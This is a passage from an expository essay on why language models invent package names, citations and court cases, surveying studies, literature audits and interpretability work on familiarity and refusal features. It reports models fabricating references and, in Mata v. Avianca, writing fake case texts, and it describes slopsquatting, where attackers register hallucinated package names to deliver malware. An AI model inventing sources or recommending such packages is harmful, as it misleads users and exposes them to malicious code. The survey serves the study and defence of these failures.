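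Another test of the pattern explanation is how closely invented names resemble real ones. Spracklen and colleagues used Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. They measured the distance from each of 76,489 invented Python names to the nearest real one:

| Distance to nearest real name | Share of invented names |
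|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 13.4% |
| 3 to 5 | 37.9% |
| 6 or more | 48.6% |

Most of the inventions are therefore not spelling mistakes. They can still follow naming patterns, because a name made entirely of familiar parts may be many edits away from every real one. The security company Aikido describes an invented npm package called `react-codeshift`, apparently a blend of the real `jscodeshift` (six edits away) and `react-codemod` (five edits away).

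Some later accounts misreport these distances. Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem* attributes to Aikido the claim that 38% of the invented names were blends of two real packages and 51% were pure fabrications. The study did not classify names by how a model formed them. The 38% appears to be the share with a distance of 3 to 5.

The 2024 test offers weak evidence against a shared naming pattern. Of the distinct invented names, 81% each came from only one model, even though several models belonged to the same families. If a convention determined each name, the models should have agreed more often, but most conventions allow many names for the same thing. A package for reading YAML files could have dozens of plausible names, whereas an AWS function has to follow strict rules.

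### Rare functions and new packages

Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, tested whether models make more errors with obscure functions. They wrote 622 Python tasks, each requiring a particular function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. They counted how often each function appeared in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code that developers use for pretraining. To check an answer, they built a dummy function that accepted the same arguments as the real one, and counted the model's call as valid if the dummy accepted it. The models always chose the most probable token instead of sampling.

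| Model | Valid calls, 101 or more appearances | Valid calls, 11–100 | Valid calls, 0–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 84.39% | 37.33% | 11.61% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.78% | 57.33% | 24.72% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.24% | 70.00% | 34.83% |
| GPT-4o | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% |

The same trend appeared in all 12 models tested. One would expect this if each use of a real function teaches a model not to write something else there, though repetition also makes the correct name easier to remember.

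A model may also make an invalid call without inventing a function, by picking the wrong real function or giving the right one the wrong arguments. When Jain and colleagues put the correct function's name in the prompt, StarCoder2-3B's average rate of valid calls rose only from 41.80% to 52.73%. When they also added the list of arguments, it rose to 86.82%. Wrong arguments therefore seem to have caused many of that model's failures.

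The lowest frequency band covers functions that appear zero to ten times in the collection, so the experiment cannot test the mathematical bound for facts seen exactly once. The results also show that generalising from names can be useful, since GPT-4o got more than a third of the rarest functions right and regular naming probably helped it guess some of them.

Models also often invent names when the topic is new. All 16 models in Spracklen and colleagues' study invented Python packages about 10% more often for questions and packages that had become popular in the previous year. Coding agents, which carry out commands as well as write them, have to recall the owner of a GitHub repository when a user gives only its name. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, found that the models underlying such agents invented the owner for 92% of recent trending repositories.

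Rarity doesn't explain every invented package. Spracklen and colleagues based half of their prompts on the most downloaded packages, so a popular package should have existed for almost all of those tasks. On the Python prompts in that half, CodeLlama 7B still invented 21.51% of the packages it named, and GPT-4 Turbo invented 3.29%. A model that lists several packages for one task may name the popular one and then add others that don't exist. Rarity also explains only why a model lacks the right name, not which wrong name it writes or why it writes any name at all.

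### Names from other programming languages

A model might also suggest a real package from the wrong language. Spracklen and colleagues found that 6,705 of the invented Python names, or 8.7%, were the names of real JavaScript packages. The eight other registries they checked, including those for Rust and Ruby, together contained only 0.8% of the invented names.

Even the 8.7% may overstate how often models confuse Python packages with npm ones. The researchers put the size of npm at 5.1 million packages, about nine times the size of PyPI at the time, so a plausible name that a model invents for Python will sometimes match an npm package by coincidence. To tell the two apart, one could compare the 8.7% with the match rate for plausible names from a source with no npm data, or check whether the matching npm package does what the user asked for. Whether the matches come from confusion or coincidence,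 more than 90% of the invented Python names need another explanation.

The results for Python and JavaScript have also reversed. Spracklen and colleagues found that models in 2024 invented packages more often in JavaScript (21.3% on average) than in Python (15.8%), and this was true of every model tested in both languages. In Churilov's test, all five models did worse in Python, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points. He suggests that newer models have learned npm's conventions better than Python's, which mix underscores, dots and dashes and often give a package and its module different names. The two studies also collected names differently, which could have contributed to the reversal.

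### Functions that developers removed or renamed

Training text includes code from many years, so a model may reproduce the name of a package or function that once existed but has since been removed.

Deleted packages account for almost none of the invented names. Spracklen and colleagues identified 12,871 packages that had been on PyPI between 2020 and 2022 but had since disappeared. The models produced only 133 of them, which is 0.17% of the invented Python names.

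It matters more for functions, because libraries change often. Developers usually mark an old function as deprecated, which tells users to stop using it, before they remove it. According to *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), an earlier study found that 37.4% of GPT-3.5's API calls were deprecated. Many of these functions still existed, so a deprecated call is not necessarily a call to a nonexistent function.

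Whether a function exists can also depend on which version of a library the user has installed. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), which tests whether models can write code for a given version, includes a task that needs a Bessel function. Recent versions of the PyTorch library provide it as `torch.special.i0`, but programmers whose version predates `torch.special` have to use `scipy.special.i0` from another library. A coding assistant failed this task even though it could search the web.

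In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models stop using old functions when told that a library has changed. They collected 270 changes to Python libraries, all in versions released after December 2023, and described each one to 11 models. For example, they told the models that SciPy had removed `scipy.histogram` from its main namespace and that programmers should use `numpy.histogram` instead. The models tried to follow the change in 74.64% of cases, and 42.55% of those attempts ran successfully. Adding the full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.36%.

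When a model did not follow the change, it left out the new function in 42.1% of cases and used the old one in only 16.4%. Invented functions were also common. The models had just received a correct description, so a lack of information about the new function cannot fully explain these failures. The 11 models came from the CodeLlama, DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini generations, and newer ones may follow such descriptions better.

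### False names in the user's request

Sometimes the user supplies the false name. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) criticises a benchmark that tells models to call the real function `numpy.argsort` with a made-up argument, `reverse`. The argument sounds right because Python's own sorting function has one with the same name. A model that writes it has followed its instructions, and its error, if it is one, is accepting the request as valid.

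Requests of this kind cannot explain most of the invented packages in these experiments, because many of the prompts described a task and left the choice of package to the model. A language model wrote half of the prompts, so a few did contain a doubtful name. One was a request for code that uses "the 'limiter' library" with the web framework Flask, probably a reference to the package Flask-Limiter. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) tests models on prompts that refer to fictional packages as well as real ones, which helps to separate the packages a model invents from those it accepts from a user.

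### Training on valid packages only

Spracklen and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of invented packages. In one experiment directly relevant to missing negative examples, they took the models' answers from the main test, deleted every answer with an invented package, and fine-tuned two models on the remaining 560,000. The share of invented packages fell from 16.14% to 2.66% for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, and from 26.28% to 10.27% for CodeLlama 7B.

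The models' error rates fell even though this training contained only examples of valid packages and no labelled errors, so a lack of labelled errors cannot have been the only cause of the high rates. However, the researchers needed the registries to decide which answers to delete, so information about which packages don't exist shaped the training data even though the models never saw it. Part of the improvement may also be due to memorization, since the training answers came from the prompts of the main experiment.

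The fine-tuned models wrote worse code. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, DeepSeek Coder's score fell from 51.4% to 25.3% and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. The training may have pushed the models towards a smaller set of familiar packages, similar to how Miao and Kearns reduced false statements by repeating some of the true ones.

The models could also sometimes recognise their own inventions. When asked whether a name from their own output was a valid Python package, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek Coder were right more than 75% of the time. CodeLlama accepted most names, real or not. Agrawal and colleagues found something similar for references.

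### When someone registers an invented name

An invented function usually just makes a program fail, but an invented package is more dangerous because somebody can register the name and publish harmful code under it. Anyone who follows the model's advice will then install that code. Nesbitt traces the name for this practice, "slopsquatting", to a conversation he had with Seth Larson in April 2025. Names that a model repeats are the most useful to an attacker because more users will receive them.

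In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes an early demonstration by the security researcher Bar Lanyado. Models had repeatedly suggested the nonexistent package `huggingface-cli`, so Lanyado registered the name and published a harmless package under it. It had 30,000 downloads in three months. According to Aikido, Alibaba had copied the false install command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

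So far, people seem to register few of the invented names. Of the 2,282 in Churilov's study, they registered 25 within about six months. One of these packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, some of which may belong to researchers or to people protecting users. The list of 104 shared names was accidentally public during this time, but people registered those names no more often than the rest. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the test.

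It is harder to show that a particular attack used names from a model. Root.cz reports that Koi Security linked package names in PhantomRaven, a malicious npm campaign from 2025, to slopsquatting. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) describes nearly 800 malicious npm packages published within 48 hours under plausible names. But a plausible name alone does not prove that a model suggested it.

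An invented name can also spread without an attacker. A model produced `react-codeshift` in October 2025, and by January 2026 the name appeared in 237 GitHub repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Fake Python Spellchecker Packages on PyPI Delivered Hidden Remote Access Trojan* (2026). People had copied it into instruction files for coding agents, and some of the files included instructions to install it. An Aikido researcher registered the name before an attacker did. If developers later use these repositories as training text, that text will contain the name hundreds of times in the same kind of context as real packages.

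## Invented citations and court cases

Anyone can find out whether a Python package exists by looking it up on PyPI, but no single list covers every journal article or court decision. Researchers who study invented citations check titles against several large databases, but a title missing from all of them may still belong to a real article. This is one reason two large studies published in 2026 arrived at very different figures for the same archive of medical papers.

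### How a model can assemble a false reference

References follow a fixed format, usually authors, year, title, journal, volume and pages. Each part is easy to guess because any field has a limited number of well-known authors and journals, but a correct combination is much harder to guess. Suppose 50 first authors, 20 journals and 10 years are plausible for some topic. They form 10,000 combinations, and 500 real articles would fill at most 5% of them.

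Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a way of grouping customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. One of the papers it named does not exist, but Niimi found real publications that its parts resemble:

| Part | What GPT-4.1 wrote | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | P. Chitturi, B. Raghunathan, R. Sciandra, J. Sikora | R. Chitturi and R. Raghunathan, who wrote about emotions and product preferences with V. Mahajan |
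| Title | "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | "RFM and CLV: Using Iso-Value Curves for Customer Base Analysis", by Fader, Hardie and Lee |
| Journal | *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice* | A real journal |
| Year, volume, pages | 2010, 12(1), 1–10 | No particular article |

The prompt required the authors first, so the model had to write names before it had a title. Chitturi and Raghunathan have published together, so the first name probably made the second more likely, although the model got both initials wrong. The first four words of the title match a real one. The journal was on volume 9 in 2008, so volume 12 is about right for 2010. Each part is a reasonable continuation of the text before it, but no published article has this combination. Niimi worked backwards from the output, so he cannot show that the model drew on these particular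 articles.

Models also invent DOIs, the identifiers that link to articles online. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, found that GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of its invented references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real articles on unrelated subjects.

Several of the largest studies check only titles, because a reference with the wrong authors or year may still describe a real article.

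### How often models invent references

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, reviewed six early studies and found that 51% of the 732 citations in them did not exist. The rate in individual studies ranged from 17% to 94%, partly because some were very small. In their own test of 636 references, GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%.

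Newer models still do this when they work from memory. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and found that between 14% and 95% were invalid, depending on the model. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) collected 69,557 references from ten models in four fields and scored each one out of 100 for its similarity to the closest database record, with up to 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and the year. It counted any reference that scored below 80 as hallucinated.

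This threshold is too strict for deciding whether an article exists. A perfectly correct title with the wrong authors and year scores only 60. Naser also had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it found that 71 were real. Lowering the threshold to 65 changes the results a great deal:

| Model | References given | Hallucinated, threshold 80 | Hallucinated, threshold 65 |
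|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |

Across all ten models, the rate falls from about 42% to about 17%, so most of the references Naser counted as hallucinated were probably distorted versions of real ones.

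Real references also recurred much more often than false ones. Naser gave each prompt to each model three times. References that appeared in at least two of the three replies matched a database record 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those that appeared in only one. Agreement between models predicted a match even better. Titles that three or more models produced matched 95.6% of the time, compared with 16.5% for titles that only one produced. Similarly, Agrawal and colleagues found that models often gave inconsistent authors for a reference they had invented. Some of the difference must arise because many models have learned the same famous articles.

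Invented package names were more consistent than invented titles. Spracklen and colleagues found that 43% of the prompts they repeated produced the same false package name in all ten further runs. A title has many more words than a package name, so the model has more chances to vary it. If the model had an 80% chance of repeating each word of an eight-word title, it would repeat the whole title only about 17% of the time.

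### Famous papers and obscure ones

If models invent references because they have rarely seen the real ones, they should be more accurate about widely cited articles. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), a longer version of his study, Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked the 100 records by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

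For the real papers, he measured how closely the model's record resembled the true one and compared this with the paper's citation count. The correlation with the logarithm of the count was 0.75, and the fitted line was

$$\text{similarity} \approx 0.129 + 0.088 \,\ln(\text{citations})$$

which predicts a similarity of about 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations and 0.74 for one with 1,000. Titles and first authors improved first as citations increased. Co-authors and journals were almost always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations.

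Niimi concludes that GPT-4.1 reproduces records almost word for word beyond roughly 1,200 citations. That figure is the lowest citation count among the near-perfect records, and papers above it can still be reproduced wrongly. His examples of errors include papers with 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations. For the last one, the model gave the author list from the original paper on generative adversarial networks but the title "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". Several famous papers and surveys have similar titles, and the model seems to have merged them. Being well known can therefore also cause errors, if similar papers are also well known.

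The publication year showed no relation to citation count. Niimi suggests that the model guesses the year from when a topic was most active. A simpler explanation is that his prompt asked for "recent" papers and included a sample record with the year 2023. The model wrote 2023 in all four faulty records that he prints beside the correct ones, although the papers appeared between 2020 and 2022.

The study also cannot show directly that obscurity leads a model to invent articles. An invented article has no citations, and nobody knows which real article the model would otherwise have named. Niimi found that the more-cited half of the records scored higher for accuracy, but records of invented articles fall in the less-cited half by definition.

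Comparisons between topics avoid this problem. Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on three mental disorders. It invented 6% of the references on major depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder; the last two are less familiar subjects. In Naser's test, the strict hallucination rate was 26.6% for artificial intelligence and 50.1% for structural engineering, whose papers appear mostly in subscription journals. All ten models also did worse when he asked for recent work rather than foundational work. His percentages for both kinds of request are higher than his overall rate, which he doesn't explain, so only the direction of the difference between recent and foundational work is useful.

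Rarity in this sense is much broader than the singleton rate, which counts facts that appear exactly once in the training text. A paper with 100 citations appears in 100 reference lists, and even if only a third of those lists are in the training text, the paper appears there more than 30 times. GPT-4.1 still got many details of such papers wrong. This supports Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that limited capacity may explain invented references better than their own bound does. Naser's results also support it. Llama 4 Maverick hallucinated less than the smaller Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5-mini less than GPT-5-nano, under both thresholds. But Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5, so newer models are not always better.

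### Invented references in published papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They looked up each title in two large databases, used a language model to remove references to websites and other non-academic sources, and searched Google Scholar for what remained.

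Some titles failed to match before chatbots existed, so they took the unmatched rate up to late 2022 as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. Assuming that the trend continued to December, they estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025.

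Maxim Topaz and colleagues published a separate audit of PubMed Central in *The Lancet* in May 2026, and beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* reproduces much of its text. They examined 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026, checked 97.1 million references and classified 4,046 of them, in 2,810 papers, as fabricated. They found about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023, 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

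Both teams found a sharp increase that began in mid-2024, but their estimates of how common fabricated citations are differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 hallucinated citations in PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in three years. The papers in the *Lancet* audit had about 39 verified references each, so its rate for late 2025 works out to roughly one fabricated reference in 7,700. Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27%, or one in 370, is about 20 times higher.

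Much of this gap probably comes from how Topaz and colleagues chose references to check. They kept only those with a PubMed identifier, a number PubMed gives each article it lists. An invented article has no identifier of its own, so the audit could catch it only if the reference carried another article's number. The researchers say the excluded 23% were mostly websites, books and other unindexed sources, but invented articles without a number would have been excluded too.

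They also filtered the remaining mismatches to avoid accusing authors of fabrication over a typing error. For example, they counted a badly shortened version of a real title as an error, not a fabrication. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and put the system's precision at 91%, so about 9% of the references it flagged as fabricated were probably something else. Nobody measured how many fabrications it missed. The 4,046 is therefore close to a list of confirmed cases, while the 146,932 is a statistical estimate that can't be used to identify which references are false.

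Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high if the baseline rose for other reasons. For instance, recent papers cite more recent work, which databases may take time to include. References that fail to match can still be valid. In *GhostCite*, Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 references in 56,381 papers from conferences on artificial intelligence and computer security, but 16 people spent about a month checking them and found only 739 to be invalid.

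The estimate could also be too low. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so they would have missed any invented title cited that often. They report that Google Scholar contains a growing number of entries that exist only because other papers cite them.

### What the audits can say about models

An invented reference reaches a journal only if several people fail to stop it. If a share *m* of all references comes from language models, a share *h* of those is invented, and authors and reviewers miss a share *u* of the inventions, then the rate in published papers is

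$$r = m \times h \times u$$

Suppose that 5% of references come from models, 10% of those are invented, and half of the invented ones are published. The published rate is then 0.25%, close to the estimate for PubMed Central. But the rate is also 0.25% if only 1% of references come from models, half of those are invented, and half of the invented ones are again published. The rate in journals can therefore rise even if models invent less each year, as long as enough new users rely on them.

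Zhao and colleagues found that authors who cited hallucinated work on arXiv had published 62% fewer earlier papers than comparable authors, and that small teams cited such work more than large ones. In a sample of bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the journal version. In Xu and colleagues' survey of 94 researchers, 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting in reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers that the *Lancet* audit identified.

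Some of the false references may not have come from a language model. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues could not determine the cause, and that they mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research papers. People also made citation errors long before chatbots. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* hypothesizes that researchers rarely invent references themselves. Xu and colleagues mention early studies that found entirely nonexistent sources in academic papers. In their own data, an average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 contained an invalid citation, compared with 1.61% in 2025.

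Human error on this scale could explain a steady background rate but not a twelvefold rise within about two years. Zhao and colleagues also found more unmatched references in papers whose wording resembled that of language models, and in fields where such papers were common. Paper mills are harder to rule out, since they can use language models too. But in the *Lancet* audit, 91% of affected papers had only one or two false references, although one paper had 18 out of 30. Ordinary authors accepting some of a chatbot's suggestions would explain this pattern more easily than papers written entirely by a machine.

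### Credit for famous researchers

If models build false references out of familiar parts, the names in them should often belong to well-known people. Zhao and colleagues tested this on arXiv by matching the names in unmatched references to real researchers who worked on similar subjects. Those researchers had published 68.8% more papers and received 58.3% more citations than the researchers named in comparable real references.

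However, authors in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely to match any real researcher. Models therefore seem to invent some names and borrow others, and the borrowed ones tend to be prominent. The false references also listed fewer authors than real ones, and the senior author was less often last, the customary position in many sciences. A model that copied whole author lists would have preserved these patterns, so this is further evidence that it combines names from different places.

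The preference for famous people also appears in real references. Zhao and colleagues found a similar preference among the real references in the same papers. In Naser's test, the real articles that models named had median citation counts between 359 and 1,133, depending on the model, while typical articles in those fields had 50 to 100. Frequent names are more probable in a model's output, whether or not those people wrote the works the model credits to them.

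Like the invented package name `react-codeshift`, a false reference can spread once it is public. Other authors may copy it from a reference list without looking for the article, so a reference that a model invented once can end up in several papers and in the training text of later models.

### Court cases

References to court decisions are as regular as those to articles. They name the parties and usually give the court, the year, and a volume and page in a series of law reports. The best-known invented references come from *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. In 2023, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to find precedents against dismissal and cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* and *Shaboon v. Egyptair*. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists six, all of which pair a surname with a real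 airline, as a relevant precedent would.

When the other side and the court questioned these cases, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more false citations. It had first named nonexistent cases when asked for precedents, then described them when given their names. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had defended the citations after learning of the problem.

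In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked models specific questions about randomly chosen US federal cases. GPT-4 hallucinated in 58% of its answers and Llama 2 in 88%. The models did better on Supreme Court decisions and other prominent cases than on obscure ones from lower courts, much as they do with scientific papers. Most of the questions were about real cases, so the percentages mainly measure how often models got facts wrong, not how often they would invent a case when asked for precedents.

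Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material. It listed 206 cases in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the vendor Vaquill. The database grew by about four cases a day up to May and about five a day afterwards.

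These figures reflect the behavior of courts and the people who appear before them more than the behavior of models. A case enters the database only if somebody notices the false material and a judge writes about it, so the total would rise if judges became more alert, even if lawyers behaved as before. The database leaves out false citations that lawyers caught before filing. It also includes false quotations and misdescribed decisions, and many of the people involved have no lawyer.

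### Why a model answers with an invention

Obscurity and familiar names can explain why a model lacks the right reference and what it writes instead, but not why it gives a reference at all. Naser put the same subject questions to his ten models without asking for references, and none of the 3,030 replies contained a formal citation. He concludes that the request causes the hallucination. His test for citations was stricter for these replies than for the others, so it could have missed informal mentions of a paper. The result also shows only that models rarely volunteer references, since a model asked for references could still give fewer than requested or say that it knows of none.

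Users may make the problem worse by asking for support for a claim they have already written. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* needed a particular kind of precedent, and there may have been none. Such a request resembles a question about a nonexistent item because it assumes that a suitable source exists. But these requests cannot be the main cause of the invented citations in Niimi's and Naser's tests, which asked about subjects with large literatures. Researchers could measure the effect by asking a model to support two similar claims, one supported by many articles and the other by none.

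Niimi's test also gave GPT-4.1 no way to search. A model that looks up each title before giving it needs to guess much less, but search does not eliminate the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, although the study counted false statements about real cases as well as invented cases. Zhao and colleagues note that hallucinated citations rose fastest after mid-2024 and suggest that new research assistants with web search may have contributed. More people were also using chatbots by then, and the audit cannot separate the two explanations.

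Missing negative examples explain invented citations less well than they explain invented packages. A model rarely invents the same title twice, so a statement that one title doesn't exist would usually rule out a title the model would not have written again. Labelled errors would have the same limitation unless the model learned something general from them, such as to stop adding references when it no longer remembers any well.

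GPT-5-mini may have learned something like this. It had the lowest hallucination rate in Naser's test under both thresholds, but it gave fewer than half as many references as most of the other models. Most were to very highly cited articles, so a user who wanted less famous literature would have got less of it. We can't tell from Naser's data whether OpenAI achieved this with labelled errors, a different reward for answering, or some other method.

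## How a model recognises a name it knows

A model needs a familiarity signal, internal activity that marks a name as one it knows, to leave out references it barely remembers. Srinivas and colleagues found one in the Pythia models, where a probe could usually distinguish real names from invented ones. But a probe can show that the information is present without showing that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the answers change.

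### Finding and changing a signal

At each layer, a model has a vector of numbers for every token in the text. The individual numbers are hard to interpret, because each one tends to play a part in many unrelated tasks. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here each *dⱼ* is a direction, *aⱼ* is its strength, and *b* is a fixed vector. Researchers train the network to reproduce *x* closely while keeping almost all strengths at zero. They call each direction a feature and label it by reading the passages in which its strength is above zero. For example, they label a feature "Texas" if it is active mainly in text about Texas.

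Activation steering changes the vector while the model is running:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d_j$$

A positive *α* strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. If the model's answers change as expected, and random directions of the same size do not have this effect, the direction probably influences the answers. But a large change to the feature can produce behaviour that it never causes at its normal strength.

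### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used both methods on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and tested what the models could recall about each, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, counted it as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. All the names, including the unknown ones, belonged to real things.

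The researchers scored each feature by taking the share of known names on which it was active and subtracting the share of unknown names. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. They reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown names. To avoid picking a feature that responded only to, say, basketball players, they chose the feature whose lowest score across the four categories was highest. The best features were in the middle layers.

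The "known" feature was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

The researchers then asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown names in each category. It declined to answer some of them. When they added the "unknown" direction, it declined almost all of them, and also declined to answer about a well-known player. Removing that direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to answer about. The added vectors were about twice as large as the model's own vector, and the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and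 in Llama 3.1 8B.

The signal also affects how the model retrieves facts. Attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, normally attend more to a known name than to an unknown one when they look up its attributes. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention to the name, even for known names.

The autoencoders were trained using the base model and its pretraining text, yet the directions they found controlled refusals in the chat model. Google's fine-tuning data included examples that encourage refusals, and Ferrando and colleagues suggest that this fine-tuning used a signal the base model already had. If so, a base model can learn to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones without labelled errors. The lack of labelled errors could not then explain why an assistant fails to detect an unfamiliar name, although it may help explain why a base model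 does not decline to answer.

Gemma 2 2B had this signal but reported it poorly. When asked whether it was sure it knew a particular player or song, it favoured "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this preference only a little.

### The default of declining

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a more detailed mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement model in which 30 million interpretable features replace part of the original network. For a given prompt, they could then graph which features raised or lowered the activity of others. Because the replacement model only approximates the original, they tested the graph's predictions by changing features in the original model.

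When they gave Claude the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format, it guessed pickleball. When a user asked the same question in a chat, Claude apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. The graphs suggest the following steps:

1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is. Declining is therefore the default for the assistant.
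2. The words "Michael Batkin" activate features for unfamiliar names, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. The word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them, and the reply begins with an apology.
4. If the name is Michael Jordan instead, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the features for unfamiliar names and the "can't answer" features, and Claude answers "Basketball".

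When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features for Michael Jordan, Claude sometimes gave an uncertain reply such as "Underspecified". But activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the researchers think they found only part of the mechanism.

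The researchers' method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. The examples show that the mechanism can operate in one model, but not how many of that model's refusals or inventions the mechanism explains.

### When the model knows the name but not the answer

The same mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact the user wants. Claude was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined to answer when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors.

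Some of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude eventually declined to answer. Apparently Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, although Claude could not name one of his papers.

An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the "can't answer" features start at 1, the "known" features subtract their strength from that, and the model answers if the result is below 0.5. For Jordan, the "known" features have a strength of 1, which leaves 0, so the model answers. For Batkin, they have a strength of 0, which leaves 1, so it declines. For a name that gives them a strength of 0.6, the result is 0.4, so the model answers whether or not it knows the right answer.

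Claude's error was a wrong fact about a real paper, but the same failure could also lead to an invented title, because nothing in this mechanism ensures that the title the model writes is real. Zhao and colleagues found that false references tend to use the names of prominent researchers, and this failure could be one reason.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied errors about familiar names on a larger scale. They asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for 12,293 facts from Wikidata, then blocked attention to the name and measured how much each prediction changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if it depended on the name more than correct answers did on average. An example is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears near his name. Llama gave 1,406 wrong answers of this kind and 7,381 that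 depended less on the name.

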